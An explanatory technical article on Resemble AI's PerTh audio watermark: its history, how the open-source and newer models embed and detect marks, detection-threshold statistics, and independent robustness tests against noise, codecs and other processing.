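# PerTh, Resemble AI's watermark for synthetic speech

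## What PerTh is and what it is meant to trace

PerTh, short for "perceptual threshold", is a watermarking system for synthetic speech that Resemble AI introduced in 2023. A watermark is a signal hidden in audio that software can detect but listeners cannot hear. One neural network, the encoder, adds the watermark to a clip, and another, the decoder, checks for it later. Resemble AI built the system so that speech from its own voice generators would stay recognisable after it left the company's servers. The company has since published one version as free software and sells another to enterprises.

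The free version, which dates from 2025, carries no message. Its decoder detects only whether a mark is present, so a positive result cannot identify the user who made a clip, the customer whose account produced it or the date it was made.

The name is short for "perceptual threshold", the level below which listeners can't hear a sound. A loud sound makes quieter sounds close to it in pitch and time hard to hear, an effect called auditory masking, and PerTh hides its signal under the louder parts of speech. It does this by making small changes to a spectrogram, a table of how strong each frequency is in each short slice of time.

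The need for such a mark comes from voice cloning. Cloning software copies a person's voice from a sample and then speaks any text in that voice. According to Resemble AI's *Chatterbox* page, the company's free speech generator needs a five-second sample. Siwei Lyu argued in Fortune in December 2025 that voice cloning had crossed the "indistinguishable threshold". In *Chatterbox Multilingual v3*, Resemble AI's Jin (2026) wrote of the company's own product that identifying synthetic speech by ear had become unreliable in most languages. However, the post reports only how accurately software could transcribe the speech and includes no listening test.

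In January 2024, a fake recording of President Joe Biden's voice surfaced before the New Hampshire primary. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the recording's maker had used technology from another voice company, ElevenLabs. Anyone who receives a clip like that wants to know whether a machine generated it and who operates that machine, because the operator may have account records that lead to the person who made the clip.

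### Watermarks, metadata and detectors

A watermark helps only if someone added it beforehand. Whoever runs the generator has to pass the clip through the encoder, and whoever checks the clip needs a matching decoder. A PerTh decoder would have found nothing in the Biden recording unless someone had separately marked it. Because the mark is in the sound itself, it stays with the clip when someone copies the file or converts it to another format.

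Signed metadata is stored alongside the audio rather than in the sound itself. Under the C2PA standard, the software that makes a media file attaches a record of who created it, when and with which system, and adds a cryptographic signature so that later changes to the record can be detected. The record can hold far more detail than a watermark in speech. But a platform that re-encodes an upload can drop it without any ill intent, and a recording taken from a loudspeaker does not contain it. Resemble AI's product page, *Multimodal, imperceptible watermarks for audio, image, video and text*, claims that every platform strips metadata on upload. The claim is sweeping, and the company sells the alternative, but metadata can be lost this way.

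A deepfake detector is a classifier that uses only the sound of a clip to estimate how likely the speech is to be synthetic, so it needs no cooperation from the clip's maker. But a new generator may produce speech unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a verdict of "synthetic" does not identify the source. According to Resemble AI's *PerTh Watermarker* page, a watermark is used to answer "did this come from us?" and a detector is used to answer "is this synthetic at all?"

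PerTh is meant to identify only Resemble AI's own synthetic speech. If a PerTh decoder finds no watermark, the clip may be a real recording, a clone from another company's generator, or PerTh-marked speech that lost its watermark in handling.

A watermark decoder's true positive rate is the share of marked clips in which it finds the mark. Its false positive rate is the share of unmarked clips that it reports as marked. For a deepfake detector, the false positive rate is the share of real clips that it reports as fake. *PerTh Multimodal* (Meade, 2026) gives a true positive rate of 99.9% and a false positive rate of about 1% for one setting of PerTh's newer audio mark. Even with a low false positive rate, many alarms can be wrong when marked clips are rare. If a decoder with those rates checks 10,000 clips, of which 100 carry the mark, it will find practically all of the 100 but also flag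 about 99 of the other 9,900, so about half of its alarms will be wrong.

### Resemble AI and its consent check

Zohaib Ahmed, now the chief executive, started Resemble AI with a co-founder in 2019 to supply voices for video games. In *Why a former voice AI company went all in on deepfake detection*, Ahmed (2026) recalls that studios shipped games faster than human actors could be recorded.

Before PerTh, Resemble AI tried to prevent misuse by requiring customers who wanted to clone a voice to provide a consent recording in that voice. If the recording did not match the other samples, the company blocked the clone. The launch announcement for PerTh, *Introducing Neural Speech AI Watermarker* (2023), acknowledged that a customer could fake the consent recording, but argued that anyone able to do so must already have deepfake tools. This is a reasonable but limited argument, since such a person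 gains little from one more generator. The company still called the check a start that "no longer is enough" and offered the watermark as an additional layer. Unlike the consent check, which can prevent a clone from being made, the watermark only leaves a trace for use afterwards.

A 2025 test by Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, supported the company's doubts. Investigators tried to clone an employee's voice with six companies' commercial tools. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Resemble AI was not among the four, because it required audio recorded in real time for a first clone. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that the investigators got round this rule by playing an existing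 recording of the employee, though they did not find the resulting impersonation "compelling". Comparing voices would not have prevented this, since the recording was of the employee's own voice.

The check also doesn't cover people who run Chatterbox on their own computers. They don't need an account, and Resemble AI only tells them to use a voice they have permission to use. The watermark is the company's only technical means of tracing the speech they generate.

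### From the 2023 launch to PerTh Multimodal

Resemble AI announced PerTh on 31 January 2023. The company's site also carries the same text under the title *Neural Speech Watermarker* (2023), dated 18 December, but the January date fits the record better because the company was already posting about upgrades to PerTh in June. *Resemble AI Creates Synthetic Audio Watermark to Tag Deepfake Speech* (Schwartz, 2023) covered the launch and quoted Ahmed's promise to give the watermark to all users shortly and to open-source the model.

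Resemble AI's June post, *AI Security* (2023), describes PerTh as originally an internal tool for tagging the company's own output. That may explain how PerTh could have marked every file of the synthetic Andy Warhol voice in the Netflix documentary *The Andy Warhol Diaries*, as the product page says, even though the documentary came out the year before PerTh's launch.

In the same post, Resemble AI widened PerTh's intended use. It said it could now pinpoint where in a file the mark sits and mark any audio, whatever its origin. It also said the mark persists when someone trains another speech model on marked recordings. The intended customers were owners of large audio libraries, and the post used the audiobook seller Audible as an example. A publisher could mark its human-read books and later look for the mark if it suspected that someone had trained a model on them. The post illustrates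 the mark's persistence through training with a simplified diagram but gives no measurements. Once people put PerTh on recordings of human narrators, finding the mark no longer establishes by itself that the speech is synthetic.

The open-source release came more than two years after Ahmed's promise. Resemble AI's *Perth* is a Python package under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. It contains the trained weights of both the encoder and the decoder, and a third party's converted copy, Hugging Face's *perth implicit*, confirms this. Anyone can therefore add the mark to a file or look for it without an account or permission from Resemble AI.

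Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates Chatterbox's code repository to 23 April 2025 and counted nearly 6,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, by early June. Chatterbox applies PerTh by default, which is likely how most people who aren't Resemble AI customers produce marked speech without thinking about it. But speech from a Resemble AI generator can be unmarked from the start. According to Jin, the default covers copies of Chatterbox that people host themselves, while users who run the multilingual model through NVIDIA's packaged version must ask Resemble AI for a key to add the mark. On the company's own service, customers could configure watermarking for each request.

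On 24 June 2026 Resemble AI launched PerTh Multimodal, a family of rebuilt models for audio, image, video and text. Meade, the company's director of machine learning, said the new audio model fixed documented weaknesses in the old one and described the whole family as a way to meet the European Union's rule on marking AI-generated media. By August the company had stopped selling voice generation to new customers and turned to detection and watermarking. Chatterbox remains public as an unsupported archive, and existing copies can still produce speech with the older mark.

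### What each version carries

Engineers call a watermark implicit if it can only be present or absent, and explicit if it carries a message made of bits chosen by the person applying it. Research papers often use other names. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, which introduced the rival watermark AudioSeal, calls the two kinds "zero-bit" and "multi-bit". Resemble AI counts the yes-or-no answer as one bit, so its "1-bit" mark is the same kind as the literature's "zero-bit" mark.

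| Version | What it marks | Message | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerTh on Resemble AI's service, 2023 | Speech from the company's generators; other audio for customers | "Data", in an amount the launch post does not specify | Resemble AI's customers |
| Open-source PerTh, 2025 | Any audio file; Chatterbox speech by default | None | Anyone, under the MIT licence |
| PerTh Multimodal, implicit audio model, 2026 | Speech | None | Enterprise customers |
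| PerTh Multimodal, explicit audio model, 2026 | Speech | 16 bits | Enterprise customers; the company is seeking partners to evaluate it |
| PerTh Multimodal, image and video, 2026 | Images and video | Up to 256 bits | Enterprise customers |
| PerTh Multimodal, text, 2026 | Text, through small changes of wording | None | Enterprise customers |

PerTh's 16-bit mark for speech can distinguish 65,536 values, or spell two letters in ordinary computer text. On its *PerTh Multimodal Watermarker* page, Resemble AI invites customers to encode an organisation's name, a system identifier "or any string within the bit limit", but the limit for speech rules out almost every name. The mark can realistically hold only a number, which can be interpreted only with access to the table that links numbers to customers or systems.

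Customers reach the documented service through an API, which lets their own software send files to Resemble AI. According to Resemble AI's *Apply Watermark* instructions, a customer can attach a custom message to an image or a video, but the service currently ignores the message when the file is audio. For audio, the service reports whether the watermark is present and gives a confidence score. Someone who buys audio marking through the API should therefore expect a mark that can only be detected as present or absent, much as with the free package, unless Resemble AI has agreed to something else. The API's documented media types do not include text, although the launch post does.

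The versions also need different decoders. Resemble AI's *Watermarking* documentation calls the older and newer audio marks Perth v1 and Perth v2, and the service checks for each separately. In the documentation's sample result, the v1 decoder detects a mark in a clip but the v2 decoder does not. A negative result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which decoder produced it.

Resemble AI described PerTh in *RFI Related to NIST AI Executive order*, its comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as a "unique" fingerprint in each synthetic voice that lets an investigator trace the source of a deceptive clip. In Jin's more recent account of Chatterbox, which anyone can download, the mark gives only a binary signal that Chatterbox generated the audio. It doesn't identify the model version or the customer, and Jin lists both as future work.

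## How a mark is embedded, read and judged present

The source code that Resemble AI released in 2025 covers embedding a mark, reading it and deciding whether it is present. To mark a recording, the encoder turns the sound into a spectrogram, makes small changes to the low frequencies and turns the result back into sound. To check a recording, the decoder turns it into a spectrogram and reduces that to a single number. The newer audio model in PerTh Multimodal also edits a spectrogram, according to Meade, but the network sizes and settings below are those of the 2025 model.

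### Adding the mark

The code first converts the clip to 32,000 samples per second. It then measures the strength of each frequency in overlapping 64-millisecond windows, or frames, that start 10 milliseconds apart. Ten seconds of sound give about 1,000 frames, each with 1,025 frequency bins spaced about 16 Hz apart.

Every bin has a magnitude, which is the strength of the frequency, and a phase, which is the position of the wave in its cycle. PerTh changes only the magnitudes and sets the phases aside for later. It converts the magnitudes to decibels and rescales them so that −180 dB becomes 0 and +15 dB becomes 1. Adding a fixed amount on this scale multiplies the underlying strength by a fixed factor. Adding 0.01 raises the level by about 2 dB, which makes a frequency about 25% stronger. The same addition therefore makes a larger absolute change where the speech is strong and can hide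 more.

The lowest 128 bins, which reach up to 2,000 Hz, go into the encoder. This is a small convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every point in time and computes each output from nearby frames. Its seven layers together take in 15 frames on either side, so the change to any one frame depends on about a third of a second of speech. The network outputs 128 small adjustments for every frame, and the code adds these to the magnitudes. It leaves the other 897 bins unchanged.

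The network calculates its adjustments from the speech, so the mark differs from clip to clip. The function that adds the mark accepts a message from the user but does not use it, because the network has no input for one.

Resemble AI said in its launch material that it placed the data in the low frequencies most common in speech so that ordinary processing would not easily corrupt it. Meade adds that anyone trying to remove a mark from this band is likely to distort the speech. He also writes that keeping the mark in this band guarantees perfect reconstruction of the high frequencies. In the open-source model, that can hold only up to 16,000 Hz, the highest frequency that 32,000 samples per second can represent. A studio recording with a higher sample rate loses everything above that in the first conversion, although speech has little energy there.

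The code also skips frames that are too quiet, because silence has nothing to hide a mark under. It adds up the magnitudes in each frame and applies the adjustments only where the total exceeds 5% of the loudest frame's total. These magnitudes are decibel values rescaled from a floor of −180 dB, so even a pause with faint room noise is well above 5%. The code skips a frame only if it averages roughly −170 dB or less, which in practice means digital silence.

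The network had to learn in training what a listener would fail to hear, because no step in the embedding code calculates it. The settings file lists a "psychoacoustic" loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. The package doesn't contain its code, so outsiders can't check how closely the loss models auditory masking.

Finally, the code combines the changed magnitudes with the stored phases, rebuilds the waveform and converts it back to the original sample rate.

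### Reading the mark

The decoder doesn't need the original file. It converts the clip to 32,000 samples per second, computes the spectrogram and keeps the same 128 bins. Three networks with the same layout but separate weights each receive a version of this spectrogram, one stretched to 125% of its length, one unchanged and one compressed to 75%. For a ten-second clip, these versions have about 1,250, 1,000 and 750 frames. This is probably meant to handle speech that someone has sped up or slowed down, since one of the three versions may be closer to the original pace.

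Each of these branches produces a score for the mark and a weight for that score. The decoder averages both over all non-silent frames, converts the weights into shares that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the scores. For example, if the branches score 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 and their shares are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the combined score is 0.78. The code limits the result to the range from 0 to 1 and rounds it, in this case to 1, so the clip counts as marked.

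The rounding can mislead users of the command-line tool, which prints a "watermark confidence" to four decimal places. The tool calculates this figure after rounding, so for PerTh it can only be 0 or 1. A developer can switch the rounding off to see the unrounded score, but the code doesn't calibrate it as a probability, so a score of 0.78 doesn't mean a 78% chance that the clip carries a mark.

The decoder also gives one answer for the whole file, based on an average. Resemble AI says any non-silent segment is enough to recover the mark, but in a long recording that is only partly synthetic, the unmarked parts lower the average. It is therefore better to check an interview or a podcast by running the decoder on short sections as well as on the full file.

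Resemble AI's hosted service combines the results of the older and newer PerTh audio decoders into one verdict. According to the company's *Detect Watermark* instructions, the verdict is "present" if either decoder finds its mark and "absent" only if both finish and find nothing. If one finds nothing and the other is unavailable, the verdict is "inconclusive", which customers' software shouldn't treat as "absent". Because one positive result is enough for "present", the combined verdict's false positive rate can be as high as the sum of the two decoders' rates, which the instructions don't give. The service also checks for SynthID, Google's family of watermarks for AI-generated media, and lists that result separately.

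No formula gives the false positive rate of a mark that carries no message, so testers have to run the decoder on unmarked recordings and count the alarms. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) calculated in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that, even if the decoder raises no false alarms, it takes 3,688 independent recordings to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A platform that checks millions of clips would want a much lower rate, which would take a much larger test to show.

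### The placeholder watermarker

The free package also includes `DummyWatermarker`, a class that Resemble AI describes as a placeholder for testing and demonstration. It accepts the same basic commands as the real watermarker but embeds nothing. Its marking command returns the audio samples rounded to five decimal places, and its reading command ignores the audio and returns random bits, 32 by default.

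A user can select the placeholder by mistake on the command line or in a settings file. A developer may also turn to it after a failed installation. Version 1.0.1 of the package finds its network files with `pkg_resources`, a module that Python's setuptools no longer includes as of version 82, according to Setuptools' *Package Discovery and Resource Access using pkg_resources*. Without the module, the package should still load, because the code catches the import error and replaces the real watermarker with an empty value. The program then fails when it tries to create a watermarker. A developer who substitutes the placeholder to get past the error will publish unmarked speech.

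Anyone who runs PerTh can recognise the placeholder by its output. It returns a list of bits that changes each time it reads the same file, whereas the real decoder returns a single value that stays the same. With the placeholder, the command-line tool also usually shows a "confidence" near 0.5. Passing the package's automated tests doesn't rule the placeholder out, because the watermarking tests use only the placeholder. A safer check is to mark a clip, save it, and run the real decoder on both the marked and unmarked versions.

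### How many of the 16 bits must match

The explicit audio model in PerTh Multimodal embeds a 16-bit message, and some bits may be read incorrectly. Whoever checks a clip has to decide how many bits must match the expected message for the mark to count as present. Meade puts the chance of recovering each bit above 97% under ideal conditions and gives detection and false positive rates for three thresholds. The last column of the table comes from the calculation below, not from Meade.

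| Bits that must match | Marked clips detected | False positives | Marked clips detected if per-bit accuracy falls to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 99.9% | about 1% | 59.8% |
| 14 | 98.9% | about 0.2% | 35.2% |
| 15 | 91.8% | about 0.03% | 14.1% |

The binomial formula, which gives the chance of a certain number of successes in repeated independent trials, reproduces Meade's figures. If each bit matches with probability p, the chance that at least k of the 16 bits match is:

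P(at least k) = Σ C(16, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹⁶⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = 16

Here C(16, i) is the number of ways to choose which i bits match. For marked clips, p is 0.97. All 16 bits then match 61.4% of the time and exactly 15 match 30.4% of the time, so the 15-bit rule detects 91.8% of marked clips. For unmarked audio, p is set to 0.5, as if each bit were a coin flip. Of the 65,536 possible readings, one matches the message completely and 16 differ from it in a single bit, so the 15-bit rule accepts 17, or 0.026%. The 14-bit rule accepts 137 and the 13-bit rule accepts 697.

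The formula matches every rate in Meade's table to the precision given. The rates were therefore probably calculated from the 97% figure rather than measured by counting hits and misses on real recordings. Meade's wording supports this for the false positives, which he describes as the chance that "a random bit string" passes the test. The accuracy of the rates depends on the assumptions behind them.

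The per-bit accuracy is one assumption. Meade warns that the explicit 16-bit model is much less robust than the implicit one and that its accuracy may average less than 80% under some conditions. At exactly 80%, the 13-bit rule would miss about two in five marked clips. The explicit model also needs pieces of up to two seconds for high accuracy, while the implicit model works on pieces as short as half a second.

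The calculation also assumes that errors in different bits are independent, but a badly damaged clip may lose many bits at once. Suppose the decoder reads 94% of marked clips perfectly and does no better than chance on the other 6%. Its average per-bit accuracy is still 97%, but the 13-bit rule finds about 94% of marked clips instead of 99.9%.

The coin-flip assumption for unmarked audio has a similar weakness. *VideoMarkBench* (2025), a benchmark of video watermarks, justifies it by assuming that the provider picks the message at random. A random message matches each decoded bit half the time on average, even if the decoder tends to produce certain bits. But that tendency matters once the provider uses the same message on every clip. The AudioSeal paper, *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, reports that the decoder of another audio watermark, WavMark, leaned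 heavily towards 0 on unmarked speech, so the formula gave the wrong false positive rate for an all-zero message.

Even a mild bias would matter for PerTh. If its decoder returned 0 for 60% of bits on unmarked speech, that speech would pass the 13-bit rule for an all-zero message about 6.5% of the time instead of 1%. Meade doesn't report whether the decoder has such a bias. It would be safer for a customer to draw messages at random and test them on its own unmarked recordings than to number its systems 1, 2, 3, because small numbers are mostly zeros in binary.

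### Screening large collections

The choice of threshold matters most when marked clips are rare. Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 clips for one particular message and 1,000 of them carry it. With 97% per-bit accuracy and coin-flip bits in the unmarked clips, the results would be:

| Bits that must match | Marked clips found | False hits | Share of hits that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 999 | about 10,600 | 9% |
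| 14 | 989 | about 2,090 | 32% |
| 15 | 918 | about 260 | 78% |
| 16 | 614 | about 15 | 98% |

Meade recommends the 13-bit rule as the default and the 14-bit rule for legal evidence. In this example, about two thirds of the hits under the 14-bit rule would be wrong. If investigators instead apply the rule to clips they already suspect, and half of those clips carry the mark, about 99.8% of the hits will be correct. The 14-bit rule therefore makes sense for confirming a suspicion, but a platform searching a large collection needs a stricter rule or a further check on every hit.

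Kazempourradi and colleagues required a false-match probability of at most one in a million for each expected message. If each bit has a 50% chance of matching by accident, no threshold on a 16-bit message can meet that standard, because even a perfect match happens by chance once in 65,536 readings. They applied this reasoning to other 16-bit audio watermarks. Their benchmark used the open-source version of PerTh, which has no message to compare.

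False matches are more likely if the checker doesn't know which message to expect. If a company gave each of 100 customers a random number and compared every reading with the whole list, about 66% of unmarked clips would match at least one customer under the 13-bit rule, and about 2.6% would under the 15-bit rule.

Tolerance for errors also reduces the number of customers that the mark can reliably tell apart. Under the 13-bit rule, 697 of the 65,536 possible readings count as a match for each message, so at most 94 messages can be used without any reading matching two of them. Under the 15-bit rule, the limit is 3,855. A company can issue more messages, but some readings will then match more than one customer. If it picks messages at random, it also has to check for duplicates. Kazempourradi and colleagues gave 200 recordings random 16-bit messages for AudioSeal, and two of the recordings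 received the same one.

### Why the message can't serve as a signature

Meade writes that PerTh's message is "effectively public information" and that ordinary digital signatures don't work with its decoder. A digital signature is a number calculated from a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can use it to check that the key's owner signed that exact message.

The watermark does not keep its message secret. Resemble AI advertises that anyone who decodes the mark gets the identifier back, and Meade says PerTh's security depends on making the mark hard to remove, not on hiding its contents. The mark is therefore unsuitable for passwords or other secrets. Encrypting the identifier would hide its meaning but would not prove who put it there, because the same encrypted bits could appear in another clip.

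A signature also needs far more space and accuracy than PerTh offers. Ed25519, a common signature scheme, produces 512-bit signatures, 32 times as long as PerTh's audio message. The check fails if even one bit is wrong, and accepting near matches would defeat the signature's purpose. At 97% accuracy per bit, all 512 bits would be read correctly only about once in six million attempts.

Other watermarks can carry a signature in sound if they add enough redundancy to repair errors. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking*, put a complete Ed25519 signature and a short message, 1,160 bits with error correction, into ten-second clips. They tested 1,905 speech clips under eight conditions, including compression, cropping and no processing, and between 98.3% and 99.8% of the signatures passed the check. The verifier accepted no unsigned clips and no signatures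 checked against the wrong key. So Meade's objection applies to reading a signature without error correction, not to every audio watermark.

The larger payload reduced sound quality. The signed clips scored 3.82 on PESQ, a standard software estimate of speech quality, while Yang and colleagues cite a score of about 4.47 for AudioSeal, which carries far less data. The default signature covers only the embedded message, so it proves who signed that message but not that the surrounding speech is authentic. An optional mode ties the signature to the sound as well.

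*MerkleSpeech* (2026) proposes keeping the signature outside the audio and embedding only a pointer to a signed record. The record contains fingerprints of short stretches of the speech, so a checker can test whether the record belongs to that recording. A pointer needs much less space than a signature, but a 16-bit pointer could identify at most 65,536 records.

For customers who need "strong cryptographic ownership guarantees", Meade suggests a custom model for each user. A privately trained encoder and decoder would make it harder for outsiders to produce that customer's mark. But the protection would depend on keeping the networks secret, and outsiders could not verify the mark independently, unlike a digital signature, which anyone can verify with a public key.

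## How well the mark survives, and what tests have found

Resemble AI has said since 2023 that PerTh's mark survives nearly all ordinary handling of a clip. Outside researchers appear to have tested only the open-source model. They detected the mark in almost every untouched clip and after some kinds of processing, but failed to detect it in a substantial share of clips after adding noise, compressing to MP3 or applying a neural codec.

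### The company's claims

In its launch material, Resemble AI reported "nearly 100%" data recovery after resampling and re-encoding, and said the mark also tolerates speed changes and conversion to MP3. It supported this with a chart of results for a set of distortions, but the accompanying text doesn't give the number of clips, the strength of the distortions or the false positive rate. A high recovery rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate, because a decoder that reported a mark in every clip would also find every marked one.

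The claim about resampling is plausible, since the mark sits below 2,000 Hz. Telephone audio, at 8,000 samples per second, can hold frequencies up to 4,000 Hz. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that converting audio to that rate and back preserved the main band of AudioSeal's mark, which also lies mostly below about 2,000 Hz.

Resemble AI claims that PerTh persists in speech models trained on marked recordings, but nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of this. Tests of other marks suggest that persistence depends heavily on the model. In *LambdaMark*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested AudioMarkNet, an earlier watermark built to survive such training. Like PerTh, it favours the low frequencies and the louder parts of speech. The team trained three audio generators further on 2,500 marked recordings and produced 100 clips with each. The decoder found the mark in every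 clip from one generator and in none from the other two.

Li and colleagues' own watermark changes a more abstract representation of the speech, and it carried over to all three generators. Its decoder found the mark in 69% to 100% of clips, depending on the generator, the recordings and the training method. The mark transferred less well to a fourth generator, which builds speech from discrete codes. The decoder recovered only 74% of the bits from that generator, even after the team strengthened the mark. An audiobook publisher that wants to use PerTh to catch unauthorised training should therefore ask for measurements on the types of model it is worried about.

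### Four weak points in the first version

In June 2026 Meade wrote that four kinds of distortion had "consistently degraded" recovery of the older audio mark:

- pitch shifting
- low-pass filtering, which removes high frequencies
- added noise
- the removal of a continuous band of frequencies

He called none of the four unusual. Audio producers routinely shift pitch, many encoders apply a low-pass filter by default, and most real recordings contain some noise. He gave no detection rates for them.

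This account conflicts with the company's marketing, unless the two describe different models. Resemble AI's *An invisible watermark for every voice we generate*, an undated product page, claims near-100% recovery across a "typical attack suite" and lists pitch shifting, low-pass filtering and added noise among the attack types. The page concedes that no watermark is "unconditionally unremovable". Meade had a commercial reason to stress the old model's faults because he was introducing its replacement, but outside measurements support him on noise.

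Changes of pitch cause trouble partly because the open-source decoder applies separate weights to each frequency bin, and a change of pitch moves the mark to bins with different weights. The decoder's three branches compensate for changes of speed but not of pitch. The claim that the mark tolerates speed changes is therefore more convincing for software that keeps the pitch constant than for simple fast playback, which raises the pitch. The weakness to low-pass filters is more surprising, because they mostly keep the low frequencies that carry the mark. Meade doesn't describe the filters that caused the problem.

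### How the training changed

A watermark's decoder learns to cope with damage by practising on damaged examples. In the open-source package, the training code can distort a spectrogram just before the decoder reads it. It has four distortions, each with its own chance of being switched on:

- In one pass in eight, it adds mild random noise to the spectrogram.
- In one pass in four, it converts the spectrogram to sound and back.
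- In one pass in eight, it shifts the spectrogram by 10 to 120 milliseconds.
- In one pass in eight, it stretches or compresses the spectrogram by up to 10%.

The code makes these choices independently, so even with distortions enabled, the chance that the decoder trains on undamaged input is 7/8 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 7/8, or about 50%.

In real use, every marked clip is converted from a spectrogram to sound and back, which can blur the mark slightly. Neighbouring frames of a spectrogram overlap, and the encoder's edits may leave them with slightly different versions of the sound they share. Converting the frames to sound blends those versions.

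The noise added in this training changes the level of each frequency by roughly 2 dB, whether loud or quiet. Real background noise, by contrast, barely affects the loud parts of speech but can completely mask the quiet parts. In a code comment, the developers asked whether to add noise to the sound itself, but they had not done so in the released version.

| Distortion | Released training code | PerTh Multimodal, according to Meade |
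|---|---|---|
| Noise | Mild, on the spectrogram only | On the spectrogram and on the waveform |
| Pitch shifting | No | Yes |
| Filtering | No | Yes |
| Removal of frequency bands | No | Yes |
| Compression and re-encoding | No | Yes |
| Reverberation | No | Yes |
| Time shift | Yes | Not named |
| Time stretch | Up to 10% | Not named for audio |

The older training code omits three of the four weak points and includes the fourth, noise, only in a mild form. According to the product page, training also simulated re-encoding, but the Resemble AI package contains no such step. The company may have trained the released weights with a different version of the code, so the package doesn't show for certain what the network was trained on.

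PerTh Multimodal also changes how often each distortion appears during training. The software periodically measures the decoder's accuracy on separate recordings for each type of distortion, then selects the types with poor results more often. This is called hard-example mining.

A wider set of distortions is also harder to build, because training requires calculating how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and many audio effects don't allow that calculation. Meade's team either wrote versions of these effects that allow it or used an approximation that passes the error signal through the effect as if the effect had left the audio unchanged.

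The post reports near-100% accuracy on "all internal audio metrics", but its text doesn't break this down by distortion, so it is unclear how far the new training fixed each of the four weak points.

Work on other watermarks gives a reason for caution. In *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*, Özer, Choi and colleagues (2025) retrained two watermarks, AudioSeal and SilentCipher, on a broad set of distortions. Retraining often helped. For example, it raised AudioSeal's bit accuracy from 18% to 98% on clips whose waveform had been turned upside down, an inaudible change. But after clips passed through one neural codec, the decoders recovered essentially no complete messages from either watermark, with or without retraining.

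Özer and colleagues think codecs and watermarks fundamentally conflict, because a codec saves space by discarding what listeners can't hear, and a watermark hides in that part of the sound. Meade acknowledges that training on varied distortions alone is not enough and presents hard-example mining as the answer. His examples of training distortions for audio don't include a neural codec, although he says the list is incomplete.

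He states two limits of the new version. The explicit mark is less robust, with accuracy that can fall below 80% per bit, and the company has tested the audio models only on speech. Their performance on music or environmental sound is therefore unknown, and a customer who adds music to a voice-over has reason to test the finished mix. The models may still work well on such audio, since Özer and colleagues found that two other watermarks, AudioSeal and Timbre, worked about as well on music and environmental sounds as on speech, although their developers had trained both on speech alone.

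### Outside measurements of the open-source model

The most detailed outside test is by Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks Under Speech Enhancement*. They applied PerTh and five other watermarks to 200 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings. They set each decoder's threshold so that it flagged about 1% of 200 unmarked clips, then measured the share of watermarked clips it detected.

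The code and weights for the mark that Chatterbox applies are public, so anyone can repeat the test. The paper describes PerTh as "closed-source", which is wrong for this mark. The results don't apply to PerTh Multimodal, which is a different model.

Each of the six decoders found at least 99.5% of the marks in unprocessed clips. The table shows the detection rates after three kinds of processing. Zhong and colleagues counted a mark as removed if its detection rate fell to 10% or less.

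| Watermark | After added noise at 20 dB | After the EnCodec neural codec | After a vocoder round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerTh | 86.5% | 60.0% | 100.0% |
| AlignMark | 99.5% | 97.5% | 91.0% |
| Timbre | 98.5% | Removed | 100.0% |
| AudioSeal | 60.0% | 100.0% | Removed |
| WavMark | 28.0% | Removed | Removed |
| SilentCipher | Removed | Removed | Removed |

Only PerTh and AlignMark remained detectable under all three. AlignMark did better than PerTh on noise and the codec, but it changed the original sound noticeably more than the other marks. AudioSeal survived EnCodec completely, probably because its encoder has a similar design to the codec's, as Özer and colleagues point out.

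At 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. Five expert listeners in Özer and colleagues' study considered noise between 20 and 40 dB audible but acceptable, so a clip like this could easily circulate. PerTh's decoder missed 27 of the 200 noisy clips. It missed 80 of 200 after compression with EnCodec, a neural codec of the kind that software increasingly uses to store and transmit speech. The 95% confidence intervals for the detection rate are about 81% to 91% with noise and 53% to 67% after EnCodec.

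PerTh's perfect score after the vocoder fits its design. A vocoder rebuilds sound from the strengths of its frequencies, and PerTh embeds its mark by changing those strengths. Timbre also works on them and scored 100% too, whereas AudioSeal and WavMark add signals to the waveform, and those signals didn't survive.

Conventional noise suppression alone did little damage, leaving the average rate across the six marks at 98% or higher. But generative speech enhancement, which cleans a recording by producing new speech from it, can make most of the marks undetectable, including PerTh.

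These rates come from clear English recordings of human readers, all longer than five seconds. They may not hold for synthetic voices, other languages or very short clips. The threshold is also imprecise, since 1% of 200 unmarked clips is only two.

The free package's decoder uses a fixed threshold of 0.5, while Zhong and colleagues allowed theirs to rise above 0.5 but not to fall below it. The package should therefore find at least as many marks as they did, but it may also raise more false alarms. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that PerTh's decoder reported a mark in 4.3% of unmarked clips. If a platform checked 10,000 clips and 100 carried the mark, that rate would produce about 426 false alarms, and only about one alarm in five would be correct.

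In the same benchmark, the decoder found PerTh in only 83.3% of clips after MP3 compression, well short of the company's claim of "nearly 100%". That figure is for the subset where it did worst, not the average. PerTh also made the strongest low-frequency changes of the four marks whose effects the team compared, so an unusually faint signal can't explain the missed detections.

A single MP3 result still deserves caution. Kazempourradi and colleagues recovered all of WavMark's bits after MP3 compression, but Özer and colleagues measured a bit accuracy of only 42% under harsher MP3 conditions. The recordings, the degree of compression and the scoring method can all change the result, so a platform should test PerTh on the formats it handles.

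The free package includes a script that tests how well the mark survives. It marks one file, applies distortions such as MP3 compression, resampling and noise, and checks for the mark after each one. It doesn't cover pitch shifting, filtering or the removal of frequency bands, which are three of the four known weak points. It also never runs the decoder on an unmarked file, so users have to measure false positives separately.

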